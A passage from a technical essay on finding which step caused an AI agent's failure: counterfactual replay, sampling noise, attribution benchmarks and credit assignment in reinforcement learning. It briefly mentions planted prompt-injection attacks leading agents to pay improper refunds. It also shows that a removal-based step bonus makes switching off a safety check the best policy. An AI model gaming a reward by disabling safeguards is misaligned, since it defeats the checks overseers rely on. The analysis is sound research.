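Percentages can also mislead when a step's direct effect and its effect through later steps have opposite signs. Mahale describes a retrieval that directly supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In one numerical example, the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the effect through later steps is +0.40, or 133% of the total. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this percentage, but found that statisticians had warned against it decades ago, and now leaves it undefined when the two effects have opposite signs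 and reports how often that happens.

Resampling also gives 0 for any step where the agent always makes the same choice, such as the tool call if q is 1. Mahale recommends reporting how often resampling produced a different action. If it never did, the experiment has not tested the step. Forcing a different action would test it, but the result would describe something this agent would not have done.

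### Replaying with nothing changed

An investigator who doesn't know the original noise can still break the tie under fresh noise by choosing a better baseline. *ReplayRCA* compares each altered action with a paired placebo, in which the agent repeats its recorded action at the same step and then continues with new random draws. The agent makes its later decisions again in both versions, so any average difference between them comes from the altered action.

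On Mahale's chain, this comparison would give effects of 0 for step 0, −0.45 for the retrieval, 0 for step 2 and −0.05 for the tool call. The retrieval would also score −0.45 on a run in which the tool call did the opposite, even though the retrieval's total effect on that run under the original noise is 0. The placebo comparison measures what a retrieval of 1 tends to do, not what it did in a particular run.

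*ReplayRCA* tested a placebo by picking a random step of a failed run and repeating the agent's own action there. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Anyone who compared a repair only with the original failure would have credited the repair with all of those recoveries. Subtracting a second set of placebo runs brought the placebo's score to −0.6 points, close to the correct value of zero.

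An investigator who swaps models needs a control, because a rerun can differ from the original even without a swap. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through their tasks, rebuilt their files and continued with either the same model or another one. Gonuguntla then measured how much the remaining actions differed from the original ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Replacing a small model early in the run gave a difference of 0.94, but letting it continue gave 0.67, so most of the difference would have occurred without the swap. When a larger model started the task, the figures were 0.90 with a swap and 0.23 without one.

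### Two rules for choosing the key step

Mahale's two rules disagreed on 52 of the 60 runs of this four-step chain. One is the point-of-commitment rule, and the other selects the step with the largest total effect under the original noise.

The point-of-commitment rule selected the tool call because it is the last step whose redrawing can change the outcome. The other rule usually selected the retrieval, because the tool call normally copies the retrieval. In the remaining eight runs, the tool call had probably done the opposite of the retrieval, which should happen in about six of 60 runs. The tool call then has the larger effect, so the other rule selects it too.

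The rule that selects the point of commitment identifies the last chance to prevent the outcome, which is useful to a company deciding where to require human approval. The rule that selects the largest effect under the original noise indicates which choice made the difference in that run, which is more useful for correcting the agent's judgment. Both rules select the same step when later steps reliably carry out an earlier decision. In the refund example where the agent always pays after deciding to, that step is the decision.

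### Reusing the original noise

To measure an effect under the original noise, the investigator has to know that noise and reuse it when running the model on the changed text. A common way to choose a token is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and see where a random number falls. Suppose our agent can ask a question (probability 0.30), refund (0.40) or refuse (0.30). A random number of 0.67 falls between 0.30 and 0.70, so the agent refunds.

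Now suppose an edit changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. Refunding has become more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to each alternative. But it now occupies the range from 0.10 to 0.65, so the same random number makes the agent refuse because of the order in which we listed the options.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Gumbel-max sampler, which doesn't have this problem. It adds a separate random value to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the investigator reuses those values and the original token's probability has risen relative to every alternative's, the sampler picks that token again. The program can save memory by storing only the seeds and regenerating the values from them.

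Both samplers produce the same probabilities in ordinary use, but they produce different counterfactual outcomes for a particular run. An effect measured under the original noise therefore depends partly on how the software draws its tokens.

If nobody recorded the sampling noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer noise values that could have produced the text. Because many sets of values fit the same text, the investigator gets a range of possible counterfactuals rather than the one for the original run.

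Mahale calculated how often the original and altered runs would choose the same token if they shared a random number. When the two runs' token probabilities differed by 18%, the best possible method matched 82% of the time at any vocabulary size. The end-to-end method matched 63% of the time with 32 tokens but only 0.44% of the time with 100,000, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary size. The best method requires an extra forward pass because it needs both sets of probabilities at every draw.

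Mahale tested this on artificial probabilities, not on a language model. A real model adds another difficulty because once two texts have diverged, their fiftieth tokens may be unrelated, and giving both tokens the same noise then achieves little. Shah left direct effects out of Causal Agent Replay partly because sharing noise across diverging texts is hard.

### Restoring the agent's surroundings

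A rerun also has to start with the agent's environment in the right state. According to *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering agents after a crash, that environment can include the agent's files, its running programs and outside systems. Repeating the recorded actions to reach that state is risky because many have lasting effects. An investigator who repeated a recorded refund on a live payment system would pay the customer twice.

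Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, avoid this by restarting the agents and intercepting their calls to models and tools. The agents receive the recorded result for each call that matches the record, and the replay stops at any mismatch. From the chosen step onward, the calls run live. Across 536 failed runs, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. The method assumes that the software between calls behaves predictably and that someone has reset any outside systems.

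Saving a snapshot of the environment is another option, but the snapshot can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment or the way they restored it. For each of 24 states, they restored five copies of a snapshot, gave each copy the original run's seed, and let the script continue.

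The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. A stream of random numbers determined the tool failures. The snapshot did not record how much of the stream the live run had already used, so every copy started from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the stream, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded actions with the original seed also worked.

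Checking only the final result would have missed the problem, because the script retried every failed call until it succeeded and the final grade never changed. A model might have responded to the failures differently, but the experiment did not test that. The copies also show that, in experiments meant to use fresh noise, five reruns with the same seed and starting position can be identical. Counting them as five separate runs would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

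Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should publish a replay certificate. This is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run, with nothing edited in either. What has to agree depends on the effect the investigator wants to measure:

- For an effect under the original noise, the restored run should match the reference run step by step.
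- For an effect under fresh noise, many restored runs should produce about the same distribution of results as many reference runs, within a margin set in advance.

They found no such certificate in the earlier methods they examined. Shah's tool is meant to report how often replayed actions match, but the paper gives no figure.

A certificate also has to say what the investigator compared. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They tried two ways of handling randomness:

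| What had to match the record | Declared settings only | Random numbers reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and grading result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and grading result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Grading result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the 42-of-71 cell came from login tokens that printed differently but had no effect on the databases, so calling all of those replays failures would be too strict. However, ignoring the printed text is safe only because the replays ran fixed code, whereas a live agent might have reacted to the text.

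Replays could also diverge after passing every check. In one case, two replays matched on all three measures but were at different positions in their random number sequences. When Liu and Lu instructed both to send a password reset code, the replies were identical, but the replays generated different codes, so their databases then differed. Setting the random numbers to the same position removed the difference. Both codes may have been equally valid, so this would matter only to someone who needed to reproduce the run exactly.

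### Hosted models

Even with a perfect snapshot, a model that runs on someone else's servers can respond differently to the same input. Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it choose the most likely token every time, which should remove chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test at this setting in which a large open model completed one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

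The cause is partly rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws.

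Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 completions came out the same. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *BlockLock* (2026) instead describes fixing the batch size for each deployment and protecting only the requests that need to be reproducible.

Commercial services still return different outputs for the same prompt. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports an October 2026 test that repeatedly sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt asked whether a document met a requirement. No deployment reproduced all of its outputs, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Eight of them rejected a temperature of 0, and Google's four accepted the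 setting but, according to the company's documentation, ignore it.

Suzuki also ran an open model on a single machine. With batch-invariant calculations, all 700 outputs were identical. When eight senders made requests at once without these calculations, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. Batch-invariant calculations made the run 18% slower, and outputs still changed with the type of graphics processor and the server's scheduling settings.

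The same variation affects agents. At temperature 0, Gonuguntla's small model departed from its original actions in 90–96% of the reruns with no model swap, and the larger model did so in about half. The models differed in both size and number format, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. None of the 359 unswapped reruns changed whether the agent solved its task, but this is weak evidence that outcomes are stable, because the agents originally solved at most 3% of tasks.

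An investigator who depends on a hosted model cannot count on measuring an effect with the same randomness as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent four calls to a hosted model again with the same text and seed, and none produced the same reply, while a model on their own server reproduced its replies to all 34 calls. An investigator can still compare repeated runs with a placebo on a hosted model. This can show that a decision to refund makes an improper payment more likely on average, but not whether the company would have kept its money in the original run without that decision.

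## Finding the step that made an agent fail

An auditor who can rerun an agent still has to decide which step to change, and the failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps. Researchers call the search for this step "failure attribution". Much of the work on it since 2025 has used Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which annotators marked the agent and the step at fault.

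### The decisive error

The annotators looked for a decisive error, meaning a step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the root cause. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write the test for agent i's action at step t as

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ with that action corrected) = 0, and 0 otherwise

where τ is the failed run and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The root cause is the agent and step with the smallest t for which Δ is 1.

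This is the but-for test with a correction in place of a removal, and it also misses redundant causes. Suppose our customer-support agent can only approve refunds, and the company pays overnight if an order has at least one approval. The agent approves the refund at step 3 because of the planted instruction, and again at step 5 because of the mistaken note. If we correct only one of these steps, the approval at the other still triggers the payment. Δ is therefore 0 for both steps, so neither counts as a root cause under the definition, even though either mistake alone was enough to cause the failure.

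That result assumes the agent would still make its mistake at step 5 after we corrected step 3. The definition does not specify whether later steps stay as they were or run again. If they run again and the agent reads the note more carefully, step 3 becomes the decisive error.

A step can also pass the test without being a mistake. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Reading the policy at step 5 can make the run succeed, and so can issuing the right amount at step 40. But the agent's original step 5 may have been sensible, such as looking up the order, and reading the policy at step 4 or step 1 would probably have worked too. If any helpful replacement counts as a correction, the test will tend to place the earliest decisive error too close to the start of the run. To prevent this, someone has to decide beforehand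 which steps were mistakes, and that requires a standard for what the agent should have done.

### Judging from the log

The cheapest way to apply the definition is to have a person or a language model read the log and judge what a correction would have done. When Who&When appeared in 2025, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues now report much better results:

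| Source of the failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built agent teams | 77.59% | 29.31% |
| Automatically generated teams | 76.80% | 52.00% |

Wang and colleagues' method uses a language model to divide the log into subtasks and trace which data each step passed to later ones. The model writes acceptance criteria for each subtask, then works backwards from the subtasks that failed to the step that first turned good input into a bad result. It ignores errors that the agents later corrected. Wang and colleagues call the last stage counterfactual attribution, although it doesn't involve rerunning anything.

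Some of the accuracy in this field comes from where in the run the labelled steps fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared attribution methods with rules that always name the first, middle or last step without reading the run. On Who&When, the best of these rules scored 12% for the hand-built teams and 16% for the generated ones, well below current methods. But on three sets of customer-service failures, the rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and no method they tested did as well.

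The reason is how the labels for those failures were chosen. Naagarajan and Streif define the decisive step as the one after which the agent can no longer complete the task. They find it by checking, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct actions would still produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent usually gave up while success was still possible, so the label went to the point where it gave up, normally at or near the end. On the failures with a verified step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

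A judge can score badly because it uses a different meaning of "decisive". When Naagarajan and Streif told one model that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of failures and from 5% to 31% on another.

Human labels are often judgments from reading the log, too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked annotators for the earliest step that directly caused each failure, but did not require them to test their answers. Three language models first suggested likely failure points to help the annotators understand the run. A judge's accuracy on such a benchmark measures its agreement with the annotators, and both could be wrong about whether correcting the step would have prevented the failure.

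Counting labels over many runs does not solve this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 9,199 runs in which a planted attack had led an agent to act unsafely, and found that 84.9% of the attacks had arrived in responses from online services. About the same share of the benchmark's labelled tasks, 84.6%, delivered the attack that way, so the figure does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are not clear evidence of a difference between the two routes they compared.

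### Carrying out the correction

Other methods change the run and see what happens. They differ in what they replace and how much they rerun.

*AgenTracer* labels failed runs using deliberately injected faults and replays with changed steps. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels to diagnose failures. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp relay the criticism that *AgenTracer* regenerates the whole run when it injects a fault. The steps before the fault can then change too, and those changes may have caused a different outcome.

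DoVer, a method for teams with a coordinating agent, starts with a judge's hypothesis about what went wrong, edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint, and lets the team continue from there. According to *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), DoVer divides the run into separate attempts wherever the coordinator made a new plan. If the edited run succeeds, that supports the hypothesis. If it fails again, the hypothesis may be wrong, the edit may have been too weak, or a second error may have remained.

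REFLECT tests a suspected step by inserting a repair message into the recorded conversation and running the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it also has two controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. The wrong-step control is especially useful because a repair that helps wherever it is inserted is little evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. However, REFLECT runs the repaired conversations at a temperature of 0 and the controls at 0.2, so they differ in randomness as well as in the repair.

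In *ReplayRCA*, a model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the state before that step, execute the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They measure the replacement's effect as the success rate of these runs minus that of five placebo runs, which repeat the original action. They discard or shorten any free text in the proposal so that the model cannot pass advice to the agent. The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failed runs. Grok 4.7, which scored highest, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

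One of the 62 failures shows that a plausible diagnosis may be wrong. According to the automatic check, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries had sent the customer an incomplete email.

| Proposed correction | Models | Successes out of 5 | Placebo successes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
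| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

One model chose step 42, just one step from the most popular choice, but its correction made the outcome worse. Looking up an order at step 34 sometimes worked, even though the recorded fault was in an email at step 43.

*ReplayRCA* also compared this scoring with scoring by agreement with a label. GPT-6 Astra came eighth on actual repairs, but would have come first if the label for each failure had been the step that the other models chose most often.

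### What CausalFlow's score measures

Bonagiri and colleagues define a Causal Responsibility Score, or CRS. A language model sees the step, its context and feedback on the failure, and proposes K small corrections. Each correction takes the step's place in turn, and the later steps run again. The score is

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1, …, K of [1 if the run succeeds with proposal k in place of sᵢ, otherwise 0]

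A single success among the K attempts therefore gives the step a score of 1. This shows that someone could have saved the run at that step, but not that the step was a mistake or that the agent would have done better by choosing again.

The score also depends on how many corrections the investigator tries. If each proposal independently has a probability p of rescuing the run, the chance that the step scores 1 is

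1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If p is 0.2, this probability rises from 20% with one proposal to 49% with three and 89% with ten, although the step is equally responsible in each case.

Some rescued runs might have recovered without the correction. If a run would recover by itself 27.7% of the time, as the random-step placebo runs in *ReplayRCA* did, three useless proposals would give the step a score of 1 about 62% of the time. Averaging over the proposals and subtracting the average for a placebo would prevent the score from rising with K in this way.

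The proposer's skill also matters. On the same 62 failures, Claude Haiku 5.5's corrections beat the placebo by 32.3 points at its high reasoning setting and by 47.4 at its maximum setting. A better proposer can also rescue a run at more steps. In a mathematics problem, it might write the right answer into an early step that was originally sound.

CausalFlow partly guards against this by keeping the successful correction that changes the fewest words. But a step still scores 1 even if only a drastic correction to it repairs the run. Bonagiri and colleagues report that in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps scored 1, which suggests that their proposer did not rescue runs from just any step.

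With three proposals per step, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Only the programming benchmark, MBPP, involved real reruns. For the mathematics, web search and medical browsing tasks, the method predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so 354 of the 555 repairs are predictions. The MBPP figures are also inconsistent, with 523 passes and 488 failures listed for 947 problems.

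CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as a structured log, and this lowered its initial accuracy on mathematics problems to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for a model that answered without one. Repairs raised the agent's accuracy to 88.1%, which only matched the model that did not use a log.

A further score averages the CRS with the verdicts of two AI critics, and a step is confirmed as causal if the average is at least 0.5. The critics read the log, and together they can overrule the experiment. If both reject a step whose correction rescued the run, the average is 1/3 and the step is not confirmed. If both fully endorse a step for which no correction rescued the run, the average is 2/3 and the step is confirmed.

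### One injected error and several natural ones

Another way to get reliable labels is to create the failures. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected one error and let the run continue. They built 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset for training, they kept an injection only if it changed the outcome from success to failure.

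These labels have better support than an annotator's judgment, because the same run succeeded without the error. Some can still be wrong by chance. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time from a certain point even without an injected error. A filter that checked only one continuation would keep a harmless injection one time in five. Repeated runs with and without the error would show which injections made failure more likely.

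Adding an error to a good run also answers a different question from correcting an error in a bad one. The difference is the same as between the two directions of activation patching:

| | Either of two errors is enough | The failure takes both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Add one error to a successful run | the run fails | the run still succeeds |
| Correct one error in a failed run | the run still fails | the run succeeds |

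The filter in *Who&When Pro* discards errors that cause failure only in combination, since adding one of them to a successful run does not make it fail. Each remaining failure contains one injected error that was enough by itself to cause it.

Natural failures often involve several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a benchmark of annotated agent logs, 81.1% of 143 runs contained more than one marked error, with an average of about four per run. Some of those errors may not have affected the outcome. But if two of them were each enough to cause the failure, labeling only one is arbitrary, and a judge that picks the other will be marked wrong for an equally good answer.

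Two other benchmarks start from natural failures. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) takes failed runs by agents that operate a computer, repairs every unrelated mistake before the root cause, and replays the result to check that it reaches the recorded state. The root cause is therefore a mistake an agent really made, although no agent produced the repaired run as a whole. *ParaRecover* (2026) keeps the extra errors. Its harder level contains real runs with several errors or with errors that spread, and it creates more such runs by injecting errors into runs that are already flawed.

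A high score on *Who&When Pro* would show that a judge can find one error in an otherwise successful run, where the error may stand out because the agent did not write it. This is weak evidence that the judge can diagnose a natural failure with four errors. A low score is more informative, because a judge that cannot find the only error in a run is unlikely to do better when there are several.

### When to run the test

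Liu and Li rank evidence about a step in three levels. Signals that only correlate with success are the weakest, records of which information later steps used are stronger, and executed tests are the strongest. Stronger evidence takes more work to get. For a run of 66 steps, testing one replacement at every step, with five continuations and five placebo runs each, would take 660 reruns. If a judge first narrowed the search to three steps, the tests would take 30.

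Using a judge to choose where to look seems reasonable, since a wrong guess wastes only some reruns or a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Asking several models would probably help. In *ReplayRCA*, corrections at the step other models chose most often beat the placebo by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for corrections elsewhere. Part of that gap may arise because models agree more on easy failures, which are also easier to repair. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time when it diagnosed the same failures twice, so a single diagnosis is less dependable.

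Using a judge to find the step also requires knowing that the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif had a language model decide from logs whether customer-service agents had failed, and it classified 99% of the runs as failures. Its confidence in each classification did not separate failures from successes any better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and an agent can end a successful run and a failed one with the same polite message.

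Skill at diagnosing finished runs may not carry over to live supervision either. *ReplayRCA* had some of the models watch runs in progress, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections were worth 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished failures but only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference.

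An executed test is worthwhile when someone will act on the answer, for example by retraining the agent to avoid a step, changing a policy, or stating in an incident report that one agent caused the loss. The test should include a placebo, and the report should give the number of corrections tried and name the model that proposed them.

Five of the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA* were not repaired by any of the 13 models. The paper notes that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so if no single correction works, the investigator should try correcting two steps together.

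## Rewarding steps by the effect of their removal

Developers can also use removal to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward often arrives only at the end of the run, so the algorithm must determine which earlier steps contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

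Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of work on this problem, cites a coding test in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, runs each task several times and gives every token in a run the same score, called an advantage:

A = R(τ) − average reward of the group

If an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 runs, every token in the successful runs gets 0.75 and every token in the failed ones gets −0.25. In a failed run, a bad tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

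Each step can be scored by the effect of removing it. But an agent that learns from these scores will change its behaviour to raise them, which doesn't happen when an auditor studies a finished run.

### Difference rewards and COMA

A difference reward pays each member of a team the team's result minus the result without that member's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by cᵢ)

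Here z is all the agents' actions, G is the team's score and cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's score by the same amount. Subtracting this term removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested this with up to 1,000 simple agents, each deciding whether to include one inaccurate device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents that all received the team's score struggled to learn. Agents did best when each received the team's score minus the average team score over that agent's possible actions, rather than minus the team's score under one default action. With 1,000 agents, this version beat a simple search by up to a factor of 20.

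Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used the same kind of average in a method called COMA. They point out that a suitable default action can be hard to choose. COMA's advantage is

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) Q(s, u with i's action changed to a)

where Q is the predicted reward when the agents take actions u in state s, and πᵢ(a) is the probability that agent i chooses action a. Suppose our customer-support agent refuses an improper refund 70% of the time, and that refusing is worth 1 and paying 0. The average is 0.7, so refusing gets an advantage of 0.3 and paying gets −0.7.

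Subtracting the average doesn't change what the agent learns on average. It lowers every action's score by the same amount, and the actions can't all become less likely because their probabilities must add up to 1.

### Bonuses that keep the best policy

Developers often add bonuses for useful intermediate steps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

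F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ (the potential) is any function of the state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best policy unless the developer knows more about the task.

With γ = 1, the bonuses in a run add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every run ends at the same potential, all runs from a given start earn the same total bonus. Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 0.1 each time it opens the refund policy. Opening it 50 times earns 5, more than the 1 for handling the refund correctly. If the developer instead raises the potential from 0 to 0.1 when the agent first reads the policy and returns it to 0 at the end, the agent earns 0.1 for the first reading, earns nothing for later ones, and loses the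 0.1 when the run ends.

The estimated chance of success can also serve as a potential, provided the estimates stay fixed. The reward for a step is then the amount by which it raised or lowered that chance.

A bonus for the effect of removing a step doesn't generally have this form. Suppose an agent runs two checks, either of which would block an improper refund, and earns 1 if the refund is blocked. The developer adds a bonus for each step equal to the reward that would be lost without it. If the agent runs both checks, it gets no bonus for either, because the other would still block the refund, and its total is 1. If it first switches off the second check, the first becomes essential and the agent gets a bonus of 1, for a total of 2, so the best policy under this reward disables a safeguard.

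The same measurement would be harmless if the algorithm used it only as the advantage of the step being measured. Switching off the second check doesn't change the outcome, so that step has an advantage of 0. The incentive appears when the algorithm also credits earlier steps with the bonuses for later steps.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for teams in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Subtracting the reward the team would get without an agent from the team's actual reward does not bias that agent's training, provided the subtracted reward does not depend on what the agent did.

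### Two checkers, and two steps that need each other

Now suppose the two checks belong to separate agents, and each check carries a penalty of 0.02 for computing time. While both agents check, each has a difference reward of 0, as in the OR case of the refund. Each agent's net reward is therefore −0.02, so both learn to check less often.

If the algorithm updates one agent at a time, the first stops checking and the second's check becomes worth 0.98, so the second keeps checking. If it updates both at once in large steps, both may stop, and improper refunds go through. Further training can restore a check if the agents still try one occasionally. A company that used the zeros to decide which checkers to shut down would not get this correction.

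The ordinary team reward gives each agent the same incentive, because the team earns 1 whether or not the second agent checks. When the reward depends on outcomes alone, there is a reason to keep a spare check only if the other check sometimes fails. If each checker independently misses 5% of improper refunds, the second check is worth 0.05, which is more than it costs. But there is a 60% chance that the first checker misses nothing in 10 test runs, in which case the measured effect of the second check is 0.

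The scores are different when both steps are necessary. Suppose one agent has to flag the refund and another has to put a hold on the payment. As in the AND case, each agent earns the full 1, which gives both a reason to continue.

However, the scores don't help the agents start. If neither agent acts, flagging the refund achieves nothing without the hold, and the hold never happens without the flag. Each action has an effect of 0, so training doesn't encourage either one. Tumer and Wolpert note the general problem that several agents together may be able to improve a result that no single agent can improve alone.

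### Why a good training signal can be a poor measure of responsibility

Suppose two perfectly accurate checkers act with probabilities p and q. The chance of blocking an improper refund is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the probabilities change by Δp and Δq, this chance changes by

(1 − q)Δp + (1 − p)Δq − ΔpΔq

The first two terms are the separate effects of the two changes. Both are 0 if the checkers always acted before the changes. If each checker starts skipping 1% of cases, the last term lowers the chance of blocking the refund by only 0.0001, so the sum of the separate effects is nearly right. If both stop completely, the last term is −1 and the separate effects account for none of the loss.

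Training can rely on the effect of removing each step separately because it changes behaviour a little at a time and then measures the effects again. The question of what the checks contributed concerns a much larger change.

An advantage also shrinks as an agent improves. When our support agent refuses improper refunds 70% of the time, a refusal has an advantage of 0.3. At 99%, the advantage is 0.01, although each refusal still prevents the same loss. The low score means that training can improve this behavior only slightly.

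### Four methods for language-model agents

CCPO, a method from Li, Tian and colleagues, trains a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's reward depends on the team's result minus the Solver's result without the Thinker. CCPO can't score the Solver this way because removing it would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result it gets alone.

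Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, which may differ from the value of what it wrote. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, instead replace one message with others that the same agent could have written. Their method, C3, continues the run from each alternative and calculates its advantage, which is its result minus the average result of the other alternatives. If one of two plans leads to 3 right answers out of 4 and the other leads to 1, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5.

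Deletion was also tried in 150 runs by a team of three. It shifted the scores by an average of 0.20 at the 52 points where messages seemed to matter most. The shifts went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so deletion was not consistently too harsh or too generous.

C3 restores the text record of a run. Coding agents also change files, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use environments that they can fork, meaning copy and restore partway through a task. Their method, CRR, chooses up to four decisions per run, favouring uncertain ones and those that change files. At each one, it takes a different action, continues to the end and uses

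A = R(original run) − R(alternative run)

as the advantage of the original action. They trained only on tasks that gave consistent results in three reruns.

A single alternative run makes this score noisy. If both actions lead to success half the time, the two runs will still end differently half the time, and the original action will get 1 or −1 by luck. TWICE, a method from *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026), reduces this noise by reusing the original run's later random draws, as in Mahale's tests.

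The table compares each method with a baseline that gives every step or agent the same credit. It uses CCPO's results for the model Qwen3-4B and TWICE's for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Method | Task | Baseline | With the method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 500 mathematics problems (MATH500) | 78.0% | 79.4% | extra runs without the Thinker |
| C3 | MATH500 | 74.5% | 82.8% | same number of runs |
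| CRR | software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 36.4% | 41.7% | 71% more processor time |
| TWICE | seven sets of questions that require searching | 37.4% | 42.7% | 70% more generated tokens |

CCPO improved MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models trained with GRPO, but its other results were mixed. On a smaller mathematics test, it scored 10 points higher than shared rewards with one model and 12.5 points lower with another.

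C3's gain is the largest in the table, but it came with a limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this to only 89.5%. Some of the larger gain may come from learning to answer briefly. With the 2,048-token limit, C3 did use 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, which trains a separate critic network to predict rewards. C3 saves tokens by reusing the earlier part of each run.

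With a team of two agents, C3 also assigned credit more accurately than a critic trained on the same runs. C3's ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 new continuations of each message, compared with 0.29 for the critic's ranking. But in a chain of ten agents, C3's rankings of alternative opening messages from two halves of the data were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The first agent only restated the problem, so its wording had little effect on the answer.

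CRR still led by 5 points when the baseline trained for as long on the same hardware and reached 36.7%. In a smaller test, CRR's lead disappeared when copying and replaying environments took between two and four times the resources. The CRR paper does not claim that its tests of which decisions mattered prove that each step had a causal effect.

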